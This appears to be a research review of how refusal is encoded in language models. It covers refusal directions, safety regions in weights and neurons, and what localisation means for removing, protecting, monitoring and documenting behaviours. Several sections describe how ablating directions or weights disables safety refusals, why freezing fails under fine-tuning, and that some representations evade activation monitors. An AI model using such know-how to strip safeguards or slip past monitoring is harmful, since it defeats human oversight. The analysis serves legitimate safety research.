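Any cone with at least two dimensions contains infinitely many directions, but they may all act on one mechanism. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, later layers use only the first, and a harmful request produces the activation (1, 0). Suppose also that the cone is bounded by two directions at right angles, b₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and b₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Removing b₁ leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the later layers receive half of the signal, and removing b₂ has the same effect. Removing any direction between the two takes away more than half. If the model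 refuses only when the later layers receive more than half of the signal, every direction in the cone is a disabling set, even though there is only one signal and one place where later layers use it.

This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of dimensions grows. If one signal is divided among N directions at right angles, the shares removed by ablating each direction separately total no more than the whole signal, so at least one ablation removes 1/N or less. For a five-dimensional cone around a single signal, losing a fifth of the signal or less would have to be enough to make refusal fail. This limit isn't strict in a real model, because the residual stream contains other information along these directions and later layers aren't linear, so the number of dimensions is a poor measure of how many mechanisms there are.

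However, the directions in a cone aren't entirely interchangeable. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For small samples, this stopped more refusals than using a single direction and sampling the model's answer the same number of times. The best direction therefore seems to depend partly on the request.

### Independent directions and the series test

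If two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the other's strength unchanged at that point in the network, but may change it later in the network. For example, an MLP might respond to direction u and write along direction v, so that removing u before the MLP weakens v after it. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

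They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, v) = cos(x with u removed, v)

cos(x, u) = cos(x with v removed, u)

where x is the activation at that layer, and the removal applies to all the layers before it as well. The cosine measures how strongly the activation points along a direction. In practice the team trained directions to keep these differences small at the last token of harmful prompts, so the independence is approximate.

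This standard excludes preemption, because if v were a backup that activated when u was removed, its cosine would change and the pair would fail the standard. The standard still allows the parallel and series arrangements, which can be distinguished by removing the directions one at a time.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Removing one of them led to harmful answers far more often than removing a random direction, although the effect was smaller for directions found later in the search. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the first direction led to harmful answers about 36 per cent of the time. For the requests that the model then answered, this supports the series reading, in which refusal requires all the directions together and none is a backup for another.

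Removing more of the directions together raised the rate further, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. The team take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. But, as with the neurons in Yavuz's experiment, the same pattern would appear if the directions added to a single refusal signal and different requests had different thresholds for refusal. If three directions each contribute 2 units, the model stops refusing requests that need 5 units after one removal, those that need 3 after two, and those that need 1 after three.

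The experiments show several contributions to refusal that don't depend on each other, rather than several complete mechanisms that could each produce a refusal alone. The team acknowledges that training all the directions on the same sample answers and refusals may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. Adding certain text to a prompt also weakened the first independent direction, which shows that it isn't merely a product of editing activations.

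### Recognising harm and declining to help

Several directions may affect refusal because they represent different things. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When the model wrongly accepted harmful requests, their activations at the first position were close to those of other harmful requests, but at the second they were closer to those of harmless requests that the model accepted. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

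Adding either the harmfulness direction from the first position or the refusal direction from the second made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction on a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

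They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because "No" is also a word of refusal. Commenting on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that a model answering "No" hasn't declined to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply promote whichever words of refusal fit the context. If so, it could push the model towards "No" whatever the model's judgement was. The test does show that the two directions have different effects.

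In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that harm detection feeds into refusal. They identified features related to harm and features related to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Turning down the harm features suppressed the refusal features at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. Harm detection and refusal are then successive steps, so finding both doesn't mean that the model has a backup mechanism.

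How separate the harm and refusal directions look depends on where one measures them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the harm direction at the end of the request in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and found that it had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured both directions just before the model's first word and found them closely aligned in the models where they could estimate both. By that point, information about harm may already have become a decision to refuse.

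### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are impossible, incomplete or beyond their knowledge. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

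Yet strengthening almost any of these directions affected refusal rates in much the same way. Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts it should have refused, but also nearly all harmless ones. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of only 65 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 50 per cent in Qwen-7B. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals, such as moral objections, professional disclaimers or brief expressions of confusion.

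Removal gave a different picture. The researchers measured how many harmful prompts that a model had refused it stopped refusing after they removed one category's direction, or a direction computed from all 11 categories together:

| Model | One category's direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9 to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1 to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 to 14.1% | 81.1% |

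Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a core, and a simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each direction has unit length and combines a shared part with a part of its own, so that any two have a cosine of 0.5. Removing one direction takes away half of the shared signal. The separate parts mostly cancel in the average of all 11, so removing that average takes away 11/12 of the shared signal, or about 92 per cent. If the model still refuses after losing half of the signal but not after losing 92 per cent, one shared mechanism can explain the whole table.

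The figures may also be low because the team estimated the directions at the same layer and token position for every category, while Arditi and colleagues chose the best of many candidates. The results for Gemma are also hard to reconcile. Removing the model's general safety direction changed only 1.8 per cent of refusals in this test, but the team reports elsewhere in the paper that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse.

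Sparse autoencoder features also seem to include a small core that many categories share and a longer list tied to a topic or style. The team selected features that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones, so they would have missed dormant features like those that Prakash and colleagues found. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be more varied still. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that describing 80 per cent of the variation in activations takes substantially more dimensions for mistaken refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This variation is between prompts, so a single mistaken refusal may still have only one cause.

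#### Not knowing and not being allowed

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of refusal more carefully in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: one that the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

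The researchers also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto their common direction, which sounds like nearly complete overlap. But for two directions of equal length, this figure follows from their cosine c:

projection = √((1 + c) / 2)

Even two directions at right angles would score 0.71, so the cosine is more informative. Its value means the directions could still differ considerably.

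The overlap was also asymmetric. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy. Son and colleagues propose that the decision to refuse comes first and that the model's last layers then specify the reason. Their results fit that account of how the refusal is worded. However, the model must detect earlier that the answer is unknown or the request unsafe, and the asymmetry is already present in early layers. The results would also fit two detectors that feed a shared refusal signal. The team didn't test whether removing the shared direction stops both kinds of refusal, so the direction may not be necessary for either.

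#### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, come closer to a removal test of this kind. They compared harmful requests with questions such as "What is your system prompt?" in Gemma-2-9B. The directions for the two categories had a cosine of 0.25. They then ablated the 250 sparse autoencoder features most closely associated with each category:

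| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This matches the toy model in which A handles weapons requests and B handles fraud requests. Each set matters for its own category and does little to make up for the loss of the other.

The effect in the second row of ablations is weaker than it appears, because the measure detects typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers, outright refusals of questions about the tested model fell from 65 to 40 per cent, while evasive answers rose from 35 to 50 per cent. The tested model still mostly withheld the information, but it did so more often by evasion. The effect on harmful requests was larger, but the experiment used at most 20 prompts in each category.

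Khindkar and Povarova argue that the two categories have separate circuits, not just separate detectors with a common output, because the self-reference features already matter at layer 9 and the harmful-request features only by layer 20. But separate detectors that share an output could also operate at different depths. At layer 31, ablating the harmful-request features also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as we would expect if both categories used a common output stage. The evidence is therefore better for separate detectors than for separate circuits.

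### Refusing in conversation and refusing to use tools

Refusal can also vary with what the model is able to do. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the models could use software tools to carry out the requests. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B they fell from 94.1 to 9.6 per cent. Much of the drop occurred even when the tools were available but the researchers told the model to reply in prose.

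The models still represented harm in the tool setting, since a harm direction estimated from conversations separated harmful from harmless requests there too. But with tools, a request had to produce a stronger harm signal before a model refused it. In five of the eight models, every harmful request in the test was above the refusal threshold for conversations, while the threshold for tools always fell among those requests.

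Because redundancy depends on how far a request is above the threshold, a set of components could have backups in conversation and none in tool use. A result from Rodríguez and colleagues fits this prediction. They took requests that a model refused in both settings and gradually weakened a refusal direction. The model stopped refusing in tool use first. They call this only suggestive, because the intervention may not affect the two settings equally.

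The harm signal also depends on partly different neurons in the two settings. In all seven models with a standard architecture, ablating the neurons that contributed most in one setting weakened the harm signal in that setting more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. Attention heads showed no such consistent difference. The experiment measured the harm signal, not refusal, so it doesn't establish that there are two refusal mechanisms. But a developer who locates harm-related neurons using only conversations may miss some that matter for tool use.

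### How training shapes the geometry

Why would so much refusal depend on a single direction in the first place? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to how refusals begin. Safety training often teaches a model to start its refusals with the same word, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". For each training example, the loss on that first word pushes the final activation by an amount proportional to

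w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here w_r is the output vector of the desired first word, and the bracket is the average of all words' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each word. If every refusal starts with the same word, w_r stays the same, so training keeps pushing in similar directions.

Labunets measures how far a collection of vectors spreads out by its stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

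The singular values σ measure the collection's size along its main axes, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and N if they spread equally over N perpendicular directions. For the training targets, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening word, so it is 16 for sixteen equally common openings and 1 for a single opening.

To test whether this carries over to refusal, Labunets trained copies of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals used between 1 and 16 different opening words, depending on the copy. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing their difference-in-means direction stopped fewer refusals. Labunets also found a similar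 pattern in the original model, without further training, when the selected prompts had more varied refusals in the dataset.

The evidence comes from one small model, OLMo-2 1B, and dimensionality can't be the whole explanation even there. The refusal directions and stable ranks were largely similar across the versions published from successive stages of training, but removing the direction had much less effect in the first version trained to follow instructions than in later ones.

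Refusal can also occupy more dimensions without becoming more redundant. For example, a model might have 16 openings, each with its own refusal direction at right angles to the others, and each request might activate only one of these directions. The average direction would have a cosine of 1/4 with each, so removing it would take away only 1/16 of the refusal signal on any request. The model would keep refusing, although no request would have a backup direction. Researchers could test whether varied training creates backups by estimating a direction for each opening and removing one at a time. If the corresponding refusals stopped, the training would have divided refusal among more directions without giving any request a backup.

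## Refusal in weights and neurons

A model's weights produce whatever directions it uses for refusal, so many researchers have looked for a "safety region", a small set of weights or neurons whose modification changes how the model responds to harmful requests. If a model had one stable safety region, a developer could freeze it before further training.

### The first safety regions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for such a region in two Llama-2 chat models. One of their scores, called SNIP, gives each weight w an importance of

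|w × ∂L/∂w|

where L measures how badly the model predicts a set of refusals. The score estimates how much L would change if w were zero. Removing the highest-scoring weights stopped the smaller model from refusing, but it also cut average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58 to about 35 per cent. The team then scored the weights again on harmless instructions and took the difference:

safety region = top weights for refusals − top weights for harmless instructions

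Removing this region, which contains less than 3 per cent of the weights, raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 0 to over 90 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 50 per cent. The region is therefore a disabling set. When the team also attacked the model with adversarial text or unusual sampling settings, removing less than 1 per cent of the weights was enough to disable refusal.

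Freezing important weights did little to protect the model. Wei and colleagues froze the 67 per cent of weights that ranked highest for safety, then trained the rest on 100 harmless examples. The model failed to refuse 89 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 94 per cent without freezing. The researchers suggest that training may have created new pathways around the frozen weights. A simpler possibility is that training changed the inputs to those weights. If earlier layers no longer pass on the signal that a request is harmful, refusal fails without any new pathway.

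The safety neurons of Chen, Wang and colleagues, about 5 per cent of a model's MLP neurons, are an inducing set. The team compared activations before and after safety training and selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most. Random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and the effect of sets of 20,000 fell quickly further down the ranking. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95 per cent.

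The selection of neurons is robust to random seeds, which suggests a well-defined region. But each repetition used the same training data, and the training method could only rescale MLP activations, which left it little freedom to build refusal in different ways. The repetitions did not test whether another set of harmful requests would lead to the same neurons.

### Ten datasets and ten regions

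Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, varied the requests. They propose that a safety region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Locality: changing it leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region.

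Earlier studies had mostly tested reliability and locality. To test convergent identifiability, the team took four published methods and ran three of them in full on ten datasets each. One dataset came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from a single larger collection. The team then divided the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one. They repeated this after removing the components that also ranked highly on harmless requests:

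| Score | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights that fine-tuning adds | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

(SNIP and Wanda both come from Wei's paper, and the team count them as one method. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs.)

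The lowest figure, 0.01 for NLSR on a Mistral model, may be misleading. NLSR looks at a kind of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so two training runs could make exactly the same change to the model with quite different numbers in A and B. A comparison of individual entries would then find little overlap where there is no real difference.

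The fall in overlap after the removal is more informative. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B, removing the neurons that also rank highly on harmless requests cut the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten regions contain 100 neurons between them, 62 of which are in all ten. Even if the removal spared all of the other 38, only about 7 shared neurons could remain, because 7/(7 + 38) ≈ 0.16. At least 55 of the 62 shared neurons, or nearly nine in ten, must therefore rank highly on harmless requests too, which means they are not specific to safety.

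The remaining method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. It first finds where a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests start to diverge. It then sets exact boundaries by rescaling layers and counting how many harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. Li and colleagues found the same middle layers in the first step with all ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the published counts in the second, and different datasets gave different boundaries. In Llama-2, the candidates for the last safety layer ranged from 16 to 29. Only the rough location was stable, and the evidence for that location shows where activations differ, which may not be where refusal depends on them.

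### How strict a ten-way comparison is

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region and that a well-defined one may not exist. But ten-way overlap is a harsh measure, like the strict intersection of the Pythia circuits. Suppose a true region exists, and each run independently detects each member with probability 0.9 and selects nothing else. All ten runs will agree on only

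0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

of the region, even though any two runs overlap by about 0.82. On this simple model, the overlaps of 0.28 to 0.72 in most of the team's tests correspond to detection rates of 88 to 97 per cent.

The measure gives even lower values when a method selects a fixed number of components, as SNIP does, because each missed member of the region is replaced by a component from outside it. If the detection rate is 0.9 and no outside component is selected twice, ten runs together add as many outside components as the region has members, which halves the overlap to about 0.17. The observed overlaps are still far above chance, since ten random selections of 1 per cent of a model's weights would almost certainly have no weight in common.

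Under the detection model, every member is equally easy to find, but one of the team's results suggests otherwise. They ran SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, removed the neurons that also serve harmless requests, and added the datasets one at a time. Adding another sample from the common collection last reduced the overlap by only 3.3 per cent. A uniform detection rate of 0.9 would have reduced it by about 10 per cent, so such samples must select the surviving neurons nearly every time. Adding the method's original dataset last reduced the overlap by 23.7 per cent. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of dataset rather than from sampling noise.

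The final overlap in that test was 0.19, so the nine samples from the common collection overlapped by only about 0.25 (0.19 divided by 1 − 0.237). A small group of neurons seems to appear in nearly every sample's list, while a larger group appears in only some. A ranking with no natural cutoff would produce this pattern, because neurons far above the threshold always make the list while those near it depend on the sample. Li and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that the safety region is a rough area without a precise boundary.

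### What could explain the low overlap

There are three broad explanations:

- No region exists, and refusal depends slightly on a very large number of weights.
- Several interchangeable regions exist, and the dataset determines which one a search finds.
- One region exists, and the methods measure it noisily.

The team compared which components the ten regions contain, but not what the regions do, so all three explanations remain possible. Ablation could distinguish them. If the measurement is noisy, ablating the components that most runs selected should stop refusals on every dataset, and ablating those that only one run selected should have little effect. If there is no region, ablating either group should not affect refusal much more than ablating an equal number of random components from the same layers. If there are several regions, the runs should fall into clusters, with high overlap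 within clusters and low overlap between them, and ablating the components specific to each cluster should still affect refusal.

If the regions are interchangeable in the sense that they back one another up, removing any one of them would not stop refusal, so none would pass a removal test of reliability. If two regions share few members and both pass, that would instead suggest a series structure, in which refusal depends on both. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons might compensate when a region is frozen, but evidence for this would have to come from ablations that fail to stop refusal.

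The regions could also handle different requests, in which case no request would have a backup region. When Li and colleagues built datasets from single categories of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the SNIP and Wanda regions for similar categories tended to overlap more. The correlations between category similarity and overlap ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, though each was based on only ten pairs of datasets and some could be due to chance. The correlations for SafeNeuron were much weaker, from 0.12 to 0.28.

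### Stable rankings that are wrong

A method scores well on convergent identifiability if it returns the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem by auditing seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and zeroing the row sets that number to zero.

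They ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B with 8 samples of text and again with 128, and compared the rankings. They also zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each method considered least important. A good method should choose rows that the model can spare. The table gives the resulting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which was about 11 before the removal:

| Method | Agreement between rankings | Perplexity after zeroing |
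|---|---|---|
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable methods were by far the worst at identifying which rows matter. This casts doubt on Wanda's relatively high overlaps in the ten-dataset comparison. Wanda's score depends partly on the size of each weight, which doesn't change with the dataset, so it can select similar regions across datasets even if those regions have nothing to do with refusal.

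### Deleting rows to bring refusal about

The same team used these methods to look for rows that affect refusal. They tested three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-8B on harmful requests in five domains: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. Their two main methods trace a score back to the rows that contributed to it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among components backwards, layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients while the input grows from zero to its actual value.

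The score was the model's preference for opening words such as "Unfortunately" over ones such as "Sure". Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push the model towards complying, and ranked them by

(push on harmful requests − push on similar harmless requests) − λ × importance for ordinary text

where each quantity is a rank within the layer. The last term protects rows that the model needs for language in general, and λ sets how strongly. They then zeroed the top rows and counted refusals on 500 new harmful requests and 500 harmless ones.

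In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 2 per cent of the rows, chosen with LRP, raised refusals of hateful requests from about 49 to 82 per cent. Zeroing 0.5 per cent, chosen with IG, raised them to 84 per cent. The edited models refused fewer than 2 per cent of the matched harmless requests. On a harder test of harmless requests that look harmful, the edits for hate and crime raised refusals from about 30 per cent to between 66 and 88 per cent. Those edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, from 51 per cent.

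Yet the two methods' top 1 per cent of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent in every model and domain. In Qwen3-8B, changing the method altered the selection more than changing the topic from hate to crime. LRP's rows for those two topics overlapped by 44.5 per cent, while LRP's and IG's rows for hate overlapped by 4.9 per cent. Circuits found in GPT-2 similarly depend on the analyst's choices.

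To check that the particular rows mattered, and not just their depth, the team zeroed random rows in the same layers, with the same number in each. They ran this control only for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, with three random sets for each domain:

| Domain | Rows zeroed | Refusals with LRP's rows | Refusals with random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
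| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medicine | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Law | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the random sets could include rows that matter to ordinary text. In a separate test on the same model, zeroing a random 2 per cent of rows cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68 to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The LRP edit for hate left it at about 60 per cent. Some of the control models may therefore have refused less because they were too damaged to respond sensibly. This is most likely for medicine and law, where LRP's own edits reduced mathematics accuracy to zero. A better control would zero random rows chosen from those that matter little to ordinary text.

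#### How separate the two sets are

An overlap of 5 per cent is also larger than it may seem. The top 1 per cent of rows in Llama-3.1-8B is about 13,800 rows, so two lists of that length with this overlap share about 1,300 rows, or nearly a tenth of each list. Chance would give about 140. The shared rows could account for much of the effect on refusal. To find out, the team would have to zero only the rows unique to LRP, then only those unique to IG, and see whether each group still brings about refusal. They ran a version of this test for general language ability but not for refusal.

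They also reported the overlap between sets other than the ones they zeroed. For hate in Llama-3.1-8B, LRP's zeroed set was four times the size of IG's, and both depended on the protection term. The overlap between the successful edits could therefore be higher or lower than 3 to 6 per cent.

### From inducing refusal to producing it

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace", in which zeroing any one of many different sets of rows is enough to install it. They call these sets sufficient, but in this report's terms they are inducing sets, because zeroing them causes refusals that did not occur before. This result doesn't establish what produces refusals in the unmodified model.

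The zeroed rows had been promoting *compliance*. Suppose that on some harmful request, a single mechanism contributes 5 units towards refusing, and eight rows contribute 1 unit each towards complying. The model complies, by 8 to 5. Zeroing any four rows makes it refuse, by 5 to 4. LRP might select four of them and IG the other four, so the two sets would not overlap and both would work. But the same mechanism would produce the refusal each time, so the redundancy would be in the rows that hold refusal back.

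The improvement comes from requests that the unmodified model answered. Llama-3.1-8B already refused about half of the hateful requests, and the experiment doesn't test which rows caused those refusals.

The low overlap between LRP and IG doesn't establish how many refusal directions there are. Eswar and colleagues argue that their result fits the earlier finding of several independent directions, since a mechanism with many directions would allow many separate sets of rows. But a mechanism with one direction would also allow them, because thousands of rows can affect the strength of a single direction.

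The team do not claim that their rows are necessary or unique, and they warn that calling such rows "the mechanism" would require evidence of necessity, which they did not look for in their audit. Their narrower claim, that quite different edits to the weights can increase refusal, is well supported, but it is weak evidence for redundancy in ordinary refusals.

A better test would reverse the selection, using both methods to find rows that promote refusal, then zeroing each set alone and both together while the model processes requests it normally refuses. Eswar and colleagues note that their method could be reversed this way, but they are withholding any code or edits designed to remove refusal because others could use them to disable a model's safeguards.

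Two proposed defences assume the opposite, that ordinary refusal relies on too few neurons. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a method that switches off the neurons on which refusal relies most and retrains the model without them. It also switches off random other neurons during retraining, so that refusal doesn't come to rely on another small group. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a similar method that repeatedly identifies the most important neurons as training changes them.

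This view is compatible with the evidence from zeroed rows, since a model could have a few neurons whose removal stops refusal and many rows whose removal makes it more likely. But *NeuronGuard*'s method of identifying safety neurons is open to question. It trains a classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests and selects the neurons the classifier weights most heavily. Wei and colleagues tried a similar approach on the attention heads of Llama-2-7B. Classifiers trained on more than half of the heads were over 95 per cent accurate, yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the safety region did, for the same loss of general ability. Information about harm is available in many parts of a model, and refusal may not depend on most of them.

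## Whether safety work needs a unique mechanism

Researchers can't agree on a single safety region. How much this matters depends on whether a developer wants to remove an unwanted behaviour, protect a wanted one, monitor a model for a behaviour, or document how the model produces it. A claim about location has to meet different requirements for each of these tasks.

Suppose a model has six components, and a behaviour occurs whenever components 1 and 2 are both on, or 3 and 4, or 5 and 6. Each pair is a sufficient set, and the pairs share no components. The behaviour might be unwanted, such as telling users pleasant falsehoods, or wanted, such as refusing harmful requests.

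| Task | Requirement | In the six-component model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | Breaking every sufficient set | Delete at least one component from each pair |
| Protecting | Keeping at least one sufficient set intact | Keep both members of any one pair |
| Monitoring | A signal that is present whichever set is active | Watch at least one component from each pair, or something that accompanies all three |
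| Documenting | Agreement between two competent analysts | List all three pairs |

A developer who knows only about components 1 and 2 has enough information to protect the behaviour, but not to remove it or describe it fully. None of the tasks requires the model to have only one mechanism. Documentation comes closest because it needs a single answer, but that answer can list several mechanisms.

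### Removing a behaviour

Deleting components 1 and 2 doesn't stop the behaviour if another pair can take over. Deleting 1, 3 and 5 stops it, as does deleting any of the seven other combinations that take one component from each pair. The developer can use any of these eight disabling sets and doesn't need to know the sufficient sets, provided that the deletion stops the behaviour on every kind of input that matters.

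Research on editing facts in language models shows that locating a fact may help little with changing it. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to argue that language models store facts in their middle MLP layers. They corrupted the subject of a prompt, restored a clean activation at one place, and checked whether the right answer came back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers that tracing picked out for a fact were also the best ones to edit when replacing it. The tracing results gave no insight into which layer to edit.

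Suppose several layers together contribute 6 units to the answer "Paris", and an edit makes one layer contribute 10 units to "Rome". The model will answer "Rome" whether or not the edited layer had contributed to "Paris". The edit is an inducing intervention, so its success reveals little about what produced the original answer. The original contribution to "Paris" may still be present but smaller than the new contribution to "Rome".

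Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, and tracing didn't help there either, perhaps because one layer can suppress an answer that others supply. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one version of the task, where the edit had to restore the right answer from a corrupted prompt, which is almost what tracing itself does. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

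Later work suggests that the kind of localisation matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared components chosen mainly because they preserve a model's outputs with components that carry out an identifiable step, looking up a fact. Changing the lookup components removed facts more robustly. The removal held up better when the question format changed, and the facts were harder to teach back to the model. We should expect this if several routes to an answer share the lookup step, since disrupting that step breaks all of them. A search that selects components only for preserving outputs may find just one of these routes.

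### Protecting a behaviour

Freezing components 1 and 2 during further training keeps one pair intact. Freezing components 1, 3 and 5 protects more components but no complete pair, so training could still eliminate the behaviour.

Attempts to protect refusal by freezing weights have had mixed results. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that models kept significantly more of their safety when a block of consecutive middle layers was frozen during fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Later researchers could not reproduce the exact boundaries of this block. Wei and colleagues had little success when they froze the two-thirds of weights that ranked highest for safety. The weights they left free were scattered through the network, which may have made it easier for training to change the inputs to the frozen weights. But the two studies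 also used different models and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that freezing whole layers is better.

More generally, freezing a sufficient set can fail because fine-tuning changes the rest of the network, which the usual test for sufficiency holds at constant values. Suppose components 1 and 2 together contribute 5 units towards refusing, and the model refuses if the total is above 0. If training adds a contribution of −6 elsewhere, the model stops refusing even though both components work as before.

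Protecting refusals by freezing weights therefore requires a set of components that works whatever the other components do. The certified circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* come close to this standard, but the certificate covers only the values that other components have when the model runs on a chosen family of inputs, and further training can produce values outside that range. A developer who freezes weights still has to test the model's refusals after training.

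### Monitoring a behaviour

Suppose only one pair is active at a time, and the three pairs produce 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the occurrences. A monitor on component 1 catches half of them. A monitor on components 1, 3 and 5 catches them all, because the behaviour occurs only when both members of a pair are active.

If deleting a set of on-or-off components disables a behaviour, and adding a component never stops it, then at least one component in the set is on whenever the behaviour occurs. This is because the set overlaps with every set of components sufficient for the behaviour. A developer who knows which components to delete to remove a behaviour can therefore detect every occurrence of it by watching those same components. This may produce false alarms. For example, if the behaviour needs both component 1 and component 2, component 1 can be on while component 2 is off.

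A monitor can also use a signal that doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as the signal always accompanies it. Redundancy helps because it gives the monitor more places to read the signal. In Llama-2-7B, classifiers on more than half of the attention heads could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even if refusal depends on few of those heads. The risk is that the behaviour occurs without the signal. Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that models can produce the same harmful behaviour with many different internal representations, including some that several kinds of activation monitor fail to detect.

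### Documenting a behaviour

In the six-component model, three sufficient sets tie for smallest. If two analysts each search for one, and each is equally likely to find any of the three, they will agree only a third of the time. They would agree only an eighth of the time if they searched for the smallest disabling set, because there are eight of those.

Neuroscience has had a similar problem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. In a later study, research groups reached different results from the same brain data and the same question.

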